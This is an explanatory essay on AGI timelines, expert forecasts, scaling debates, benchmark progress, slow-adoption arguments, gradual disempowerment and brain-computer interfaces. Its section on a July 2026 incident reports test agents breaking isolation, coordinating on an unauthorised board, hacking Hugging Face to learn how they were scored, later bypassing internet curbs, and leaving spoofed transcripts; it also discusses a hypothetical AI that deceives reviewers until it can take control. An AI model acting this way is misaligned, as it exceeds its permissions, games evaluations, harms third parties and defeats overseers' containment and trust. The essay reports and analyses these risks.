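The calculation is more useful for answering overconfident sceptics than for predicting dates. It assumes nothing about the kind of machine, so doubts about language models don't weaken it. Past failure to build AGI can't by itself justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Davidson points out that you would also need to have believed, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

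### What researchers expect

Two large surveys published in 2026 asked different people different questions at different times, so the eight-year gap between their results is not necessarily a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results.

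| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | December 2024 |
| What must exist | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |
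| Condition | Most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Science continues without major disruption |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | 2042 |

In the first survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Together these give roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the median date without that condition would be later. Respondents were also predicting other people's future verdict, which they may treat differently from a question about the technology itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers caught an error involving this kind of framing.

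AI Impacts uses the more demanding definition but gives the earlier date, even though its respondents answered 16 months sooner. Its sample is 1,580 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and the survey's response rate was about 10%. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The survey's median date for when machines could automate every task was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by how people respond to the wording.

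Turning the answers into one date takes further judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

The median forecasts have also changed between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence (2025)* reports an earlier survey that offered respondents years from 2012 onwards and got a median of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median was 2061, 45 years away. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, researchers from Asia then expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The median was 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT,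 which suggests that researchers were reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

Nobody can check the long-range dates yet, but experts have often underestimated AI test results. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

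These misses are a reason to raise forecasts of the next test score. They are weaker evidence about AGI, which on either definition requires machines to do nearly everything well, including work that no test covers.

### Are present methods enough?

In its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

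Opinion looked more divided in October 2026, when the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough. The poll was small and its question differed from the AAAI's, so the two results don't establish a trend. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as AGI, since 22.3% of the respondents said that it already existed.

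LeCun argues that language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without a reliable model of the world to plan with. He has illustrated the problem with a formula in which each token has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer off course, so an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. He wants machines to learn, largely from video, to predict the consequences of actions, and then to use those predictions to plan.

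Defenders of scaling reply that the errors aren't independent, because a model can correct its earlier mistakes. Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and this improves their answers, whereas the formula implies it should make them worse. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Developers now train models on images and video too, but success at programming is little evidence that this training will enable a robot to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

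People who favour scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In it he argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models are themselves built on human knowledge. He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and don't keep learning from experience as animals do.

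Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a useful starting point for learning from rewards. Developers already train models this way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This addresses part of Sutton's complaint, but the training mostly stops when a model goes into use, and notes or a long record of earlier work only partly substitute for learning on the job.

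Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel later that year that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less aptitude for other work than a classmate who practised for 100. Sutskever has an interest in this conclusion because his company depends on finding something better. The heads of companies that sell language models have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

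Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that broader training has solved this problem before. Early language models trained on a narrow selection of text generalised poorly, and later ones trained on a wide sample of the internet did much better. He expects the same improvement as developers apply reinforcement learning to more kinds of task. He may be right, but Naam found that models do far worse on real work than on METR's tasks, as one would expect from Sutskever's account.

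### How long claimed limits have lasted

Researchers designed several tests to expose such limits. The AI researcher François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike those it has seen. On the original version, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although models had become far larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

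Chollet had good reason to doubt that simply enlarging the older kind of model would be enough. But anyone who concluded that AI would keep failing at the puzzles was wrong within months, because developers had changed their method. Whether o3 used "present methods" depends on how broadly one defines the term, so both sides can claim the result as support.

The table covers three harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions and scores how efficiently it solves them compared with people. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems.

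| Test | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath before Tier 4 existed. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's reported score of 24% on the earlier problems at the end of 2024 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025.

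In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the fairest figure for comparison with other models. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a game, so some of the measured ability comes from the software around the model. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores in the FrontierMath row come from slightly different sets of problems.

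A high score shows that some combination of model, training and software can solve problems of that type. It doesn't show that the developer only enlarged an existing system, since companies disclose little about how they train their best models. All three tests also use self-contained problems whose answers a computer or an expert can check. A system could master them and still lack the ability to learn a new job over several months, which Sutton and Sutskever think is missing.

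The scores do count heavily against the argument that, because today's models fail a particular test, their successors will need a fundamentally new idea. Such failures have recently lasted between six months and a year or so.

### Later, but with less warning

Suppose the sceptics are right and a dangerous machine needs an invention that has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then about 14 years, much longer than the wait in many forecasts based on METR's trend. But the invention still has a 23% chance of arriving within five years, without any change in the trends beforehand.

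In its discussion of gradual and sudden progress, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that if present trends extend all the way to transformative systems, people will get more warning of new abilities and more time to prepare. While progress comes from scaling, governments can track spending and computing power, and researchers can study smaller versions of the systems that worry them. A new method could make much of that preparation irrelevant, including safety tests designed for language models.

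A new method could advance quickly once someone found it. Companies have already built huge data centres for language models, and if the new method ran on the same chips, its developers could scale it up in months instead of waiting years for construction. Byrnes's brain-like AI is an extreme case, because he expects it to need little computing power. A method that needed different chips, or years of experience in the physical world, would advance much more slowly.

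How much warning people get of a new method depends on whether it adds to today's models or replaces them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was an addition. It produced a surprising jump in scores, but it came from a company everyone was already watching, and outsiders could test the result. A way for language models to keep learning after release might arrive the same way. A replacement could spend years as an unimpressive research project, and a forecaster who followed only the highest scores would overlook it, just as someone who followed only aircraft speeds would have overlooked the missile.

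## Whether the rest of the world stands still

Brooks expects people to get plenty of warning about dangerous machines and to act on it. In MIT Technology Review, he writes that less intelligent and less belligerent machines will come before any superintelligence that wants to get rid of us. He expects grumpy machines before those, and annoying ones earlier still.

The warning helps only if early machines misbehave in ways that resemble the later danger and people can respond before the next generation arrives. An annoying machine gives little warning of one like Cotra's imaginary Alex, which pleases its reviewers until it can gain more by taking control.

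Brooks also argues that physical equipment changes slowly because replacing it costs money, whereas a company can release new software almost for free. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built in 1962 or earlier and expects to keep them until at least 2040. Most factories run on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one big supplier told Brooks that it aims for three software upgrades every 20 years. Many of these controllers communicate through individual cables rather than an open network.

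A takeover that required robots and automated factories would have to wait for someone to build them, and an AI system could not easily seize a factory it couldn't reach over a network. But weaknesses found in old equipment are slow to fix, and the slow pace of change in factories offers little protection against a system that can do what it needs with computers alone.

### AI as a normal technology

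The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the point about slow deployment into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Invention can happen suddenly, but the rest takes time even when the invention is very good.

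Electricity is their main example. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes are dangerous, people have another reason to go slowly. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

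Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that AI must therefore gain power, because organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies can also audit and monitor their systems and limit what they can access.

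A system that behaves well during tests to gain power would pass this kind of probation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. That may work, but it depends on research that people still have to do. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces compete in secret and have strong reasons to hand decisions to AI before their rivals do.

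*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that they conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it resembles earlier technologies. This limited objection is sound. Electricity spread slowly and never pursued a goal, so we can learn about the speed of adoption from its history, but very little about what happens after people adopt machines that make plans.

### What the adoption figures measure

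Figures on how fast people are adopting AI seem to support both sides.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | How often they used it |
| Share of US working hours spent using it, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | How much the work mattered |
| Weekly ChatGPT users, October 2025 | More than 800 million | What they used it for |
| US firms using AI, Census Bureau survey, 2026 | Up from 18% to 22% in eight months | How far each firm relied on it |

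Narayanan and Kapoor cite the figures for 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the ChatGPT figure less than three years after the product's release. It equals about a tenth of the world's population. The Census figures appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in nearly five years, or in less than three if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month. Eight months of data is too little to tell which is right. A firm also counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole business depends on it.

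In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan suggested that firms may have good reasons for holding back. If an agent with 70% accuracy completes the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can safely use it for those, but if it might fail unpredictably on any task, the firm has to check everything. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks the slowest stage, in which people reorganise their work around AI, has barely started even in software engineering.

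Many takeover scenarios begin inside an AI company, which none of these figures covers. In *AI 2027*, the machines can start improving themselves without hospitals or law firms adopting anything. Judging by Anthropic's figures on its own research, AI companies have adopted their own products far faster than the economy as a whole has, so national averages are a poor guide to how much time people have.

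### When there is too little time to adapt

The estimates that Chan and colleagues reviewed imply that progress could speed up greatly in under two years if AI research becomes self-accelerating. Legislators have been slower than that. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT came out.

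Narayanan now says that his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. But he doubts that self-improvement would lead straight to superintelligence, because some limits lie outside the laboratory. A machine might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need 10 to 15 years to test it on patients.

That is a good reason to doubt that cures would arrive overnight, but it is less reassuring about harm, since attacking a computer network requires no clinical trial. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that human attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They would rather prepare potential victims, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses, than restrict AI models that competitors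 can match within months. They also admit that governments have done disappointingly little of this preparation.

People could run out of time even without a sudden explosion. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, whereas at roughly the recent rate of 3% it takes 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, and AI would already be widespread when the most dangerous systems arrived.

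Christiano therefore agrees with Brooks that weaker machines will come first and will change the world greatly. He still thinks people could lose control by growing more dependent on machines, as *What Failure Looks Like* describes. Brooks's complaint about the printed newspaper does not apply to this scenario.

### Losing control by adapting

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that people could lose control because they adapt, even if no AI system plots against them. In their account, the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well now, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because all three need human work to function. If machines can do that work better, people lose this source of influence.

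In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have it because companies need their labour. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI is acting sensibly, and one that insists on human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Young people will also have less reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take, which will make the machines more necessary.

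People could get richer while this happens. Suppose the economy grows fivefold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%. If national income was 100 at the start, total wages would rise from 60 to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this shrinking share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

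Culture has so far depended on human minds to carry it. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems can now write stories, spread ideas and keep people company for as long as they want. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data for later models, some of which can adopt a similar character with little prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a cultural pattern could spread partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce.

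Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to keep some of their people content. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most tax comes from AI companies' profits. Automated police and armies would also remove the safeguard that human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

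The obvious remedy is for the state to tax the machines and share out the money. Citizens would then rely more on democracy to protect their income, just as the state, no longer funded by their taxes, had less need of them. Companies that profit from automation would also have more money to spend on lobbying and influencing public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario every feedback makes things worse, and people hardly fight back as they lose influence. He argues that people have historically interpreted new technologies, quarrelled over them and organised against them, and that this changed how the technologies developed. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of extending current trends while taking present attitudes for granted, which is Brooks's complaint applied to a scenario full of social change.

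Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but they don't estimate how likely it is to fail. A strike or a change of government could interrupt the process at many points, especially early on, while employers still need people. Jedlička makes the outcome they describe look less inevitable but doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

He thinks instead that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off an abrupt social upheaval, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. If he is right, the crisis could be sudden even if the technology improves smoothly.

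### The July attack and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

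The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test scored them. That goal is far narrower than ruling the world, but they cooperated to pursue it by means that nobody had approved.

The attack poses a problem for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risks of AI mainly in deployment, but these agents caused harm during an internal test, before any customer had decided to trust them. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, however, treats the attack as a failure of management and warns against exaggerating what it shows. If so, better rules and supervision could have prevented it. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a view among researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

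Hugging Face responded by replacing the affected credentials, tightening its controls, and setting up alerts that reach staff within minutes any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused more after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

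Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable. In October METR published its assessment of research inside Anthropic, the kind of outside scrutiny such agreements are meant to encourage. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2, less than two months after the September pause.

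These were mostly decisions by individual companies, which their competitors were free to ignore. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), a May issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, said that slowing down would probably be good if everyone could do it together, but that no global arrangement for doing so existed. The White House accord doesn't create such an arrangement.

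One precaution also interfered with another. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself because the US government had made the companies limit the models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face used Chinese models instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

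Brooks was right that less capable machines would cause trouble before any superintelligence existed, and that people would change their behaviour as a result. He was less right that the trouble would be expected. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

His argument that slow hardware protects against takeover remains untested, because the attack took place entirely in software. No one has tested whether institutions can keep up with machines much more capable than these, either. People could also adapt by merging with machines, but nothing in 2026 tested that.

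Brooks's expectation of repeated warnings is the hardest to check. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That prediction is a guess, but the investigators could reconstruct events only because the agents left so many messages, and noze says that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A more capable system might leave less evidence, or evidence that investigators couldn't trust.

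## Brain-computer interfaces

The most direct way for people to merge with machines would be to connect a computer to the brain. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Recent progress has been mostly in reading signals, and most of it comes from trials with people who can't move or speak because of injury or disease.

### From a neuron to a command

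A neuron fires by producing an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the movement. Much of this activity continues after a spinal injury has cut the brain off from the muscles, and in people paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

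To record individual pulses, a surgeon has to put electrodes very close to the neurons. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the method of Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, which sit about 4 millimetres deep in the area that controls the hand, according to Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026).

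Other groups lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, where each one picks up the combined activity of many neurons. This gives less detail, but *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* notes that surface electrodes may disturb less tissue and that losing a few neurons should affect their signal less.

A program called a decoder turns the recordings into commands. Researchers train it by asking the user to try to say a sentence shown on a screen or move towards a target, so they know what the user intended while the electrodes were recording.

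*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech decoder used by a 45-year-old man with ALS, who has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the electrode recordings to estimate the probability of each English speech sound. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The computer displays the words and can read them out in a copy of the voice he had before his illness. The decoder recalibrates continuously because the signals drift.

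The language model corrects many errors but can also turn a misread signal into a fluent sentence that the user didn't intend. The man rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct".

These devices decode attempted movements, including those used in speech, so they can't pick up a belief or plan that the user doesn't try to express. Neuralink has gone slightly further in its VOICE speech trial. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) reports that one participant, Kenneth Shock, trained the decoder first by speaking aloud, then by mouthing words, and finally by imagining speech without moving. But the electrodes still record from the areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords.

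### Writing to the brain

Writing to the brain means making neurons fire, or stopping them from firing, usually with an electric current. Doctors have done this for decades with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, and with deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. Infostart reports that Neuralink hopes to treat blindness next, by sending images from a camera to the part of the brain that processes vision.

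Focused ultrasound can also change how neurons behave. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment on people with severe opioid addiction. After a single 20-minute session aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, their cravings were lower for up to 90 days.

Researchers can produce sensations and alter cravings, but they haven't shown that they can give someone a new fact or a step in an argument. A machine would need to do that to contribute to a person's thinking without going through the eyes or ears. Someone with a Neuralink implant can control a chatbot by thought, but still has to read its answer.

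### Measuring speed in bits

Researchers compare devices that control a cursor by their bit rate. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The usual formula is

```
bit rate = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds
```

where *N* is the number of targets on the screen. The formula treats one target as a delete key, which is why it uses *N* − 1. It subtracts the wrong selections because the user would have to spend a correct selection undoing each one.

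Suppose the screen shows 900 squares, and in one minute the user makes 49 correct selections and one wrong one. The bit rate is the base-2 logarithm of 899 (about 9.81) times 48, the number of correct selections minus wrong ones, divided by 60 seconds. That is about 7.8 bits per second. With five mistakes among the 50 selections, the rate would be about 6.5.

The bit rate also depends on the number of targets. On a screen of 36 squares, the same 49 correct selections and one mistake give only 4.1 bits per second, so bit rates from different tasks are hard to compare.

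### What the trials have found

The table lists the main results in people. The Neuralink figures are the company's own, as summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* covers the other typing trial. A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives the speeds from two speech trials published in 2023. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives Stanford University's results from 2017.

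| Device | Participants | Speed | Accuracy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech decoder, 2026 (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words a minute in daily use | 99.2% of words in a prompted test | More than 3,800 hours at home over nearly two years |
| Cursor, same man | 1 | 2.9 bits per second | Included in bit rate | About two hours a day |
| Neuralink cursor | 21 by January 2026 | 8 to 10 bits per second for several, above 10 for one | Included in bit rate | Since January 2024 for the first |
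| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | Not given | Up to 40 words a minute | Not given | Not given |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 2 | 22 words a minute for the faster | 98.4% of words | Not given |
| Speech decoders, 2023 | 1 in each trial | 78 and 62 words a minute | About 75% of words | Research sessions |
| Stanford cursor, 2017 | 3 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second | Included in bit rate | Research sessions |

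When the man tried to speak aloud in prompted tests, the 2026 speech decoder got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute. He later switched to mouthing words silently, which took less effort. His speed in the tests rose to about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

That small drop matters over a whole sentence, and his sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors are independent, an 11-word sentence has a 90% chance of being entirely correct at 99% accuracy per word, but only 68% at 96.5%. In daily use, where he could say anything, he rated 53% of sentences as correct straight away and corrected another 13% himself. He rated 26% as mostly correct, and the rest were wrong.

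His long-term use is more impressive than either figure. He used the system on 444 of 653 days and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, which plugs into his head through wires, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help. This is one man's experience, though *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that another person with ALS used a simpler implant at home for about seven years.

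Neuralink's implant is wireless and has reached higher cursor speeds, but the public evidence for it is weaker. Some of the implant's electrode threads pulled out of the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that he still reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of his electrodes working. Neuralink then changed its methods. It says that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious adverse events.

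Neuralink designed its first trial, PRIME, to test safety. Veeva's registry listing, *Precise Robotically Implanted Brain-Computer Interface*, gives 15 planned participants and no comparison group. Syfrah's copy of the entry lists the main outcomes as adverse events over 12 months. The trial can therefore show that some people control a cursor very well, but not how well a typical patient would do. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data from the VOICE speech trial are still pending, and Neuralink acknowledges problems with speed and accuracy.

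### How many people have implants

About a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). This excludes the far larger number of people with cochlear implants or deep brain stimulators. Neuralink had implanted devices in three people in 2024 and 21 by January 2026, and reported more than 30 in November.

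On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a trial called LINK in people with ALS. Neuralink describes LINK as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for deciding whether a company may sell a device.

The LINK trial will test whether participants can control digital devices by thought in ways that make them more independent in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). It will also test long-term safety and reliability. Mynet's *FDA'dan Neuralink'e onay çıktı! Düşünceyle cihaz kontrolünde önemli adım* reports that the trial will take place at several clinical centres. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman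 (2026) stresses that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink hasn't announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

Even if LINK succeeds, the first buyers would be people with severe paralysis. Wider use would probably come slowly, because every new user would need brain surgery.

### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Will Biederman, who developed the chip that Neuralink licensed for its first implants, now runs Bridge Neurotech, which is building a wearable BCI. He told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. But the skull and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals, so sensors outside the head pick up much less than implanted electrodes do.

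Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, and Bridge both want to use ultrasound instead. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells, and the echoes show how the blood is flowing. Active neurons receive more blood, so a computer can identify which parts of the brain are active.

Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow, gives a wider but slower view of the brain than electrodes do. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, reports that it can locate changes to within about a tenth of a millimetre. But blood flow takes one to two seconds to respond to neurons, so the signal would lag a word or two behind someone speaking at 56 words a minute. Zhang adds that the safety of long-term exposure is unclear, and that systems combining reading and writing are still proofs of concept.

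Merge hopes to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more easily. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* says this would presumably require gene therapy, but that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge's first device might also sit beneath the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, in which case implanting it would still require surgery.

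Merge has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, but it has shown much less than Neuralink. The human results behind its approach come from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit co-founded by two of Merge's founders. Forest's team used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries, which is far short of decoding a sentence. Infobae reports that Merge hasn't said publicly what applications it plans, and Avvenire suggests solid results are more than a decade away.

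In June 2026 another company, Aleph, published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), Aleph describes this as a step towards a device that needs no surgery. The image shows that ultrasound can capture useful detail through bone, but it maps blood vessels and doesn't reveal what the person was thinking or trying to do.

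### Is bandwidth what separates people from AI?

Musk has always wanted Neuralink to do more than treat paralysis. At a conference in Dubai in 2017, he said that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He argued that merging biological and digital intelligence was mostly a matter of bandwidth, especially how fast information leaves the brain. He also hopes such a merger would protect humanity, though that is a separate question.

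His figure for people is close to a scientific estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks involving typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people typically perform them at around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this number measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second.

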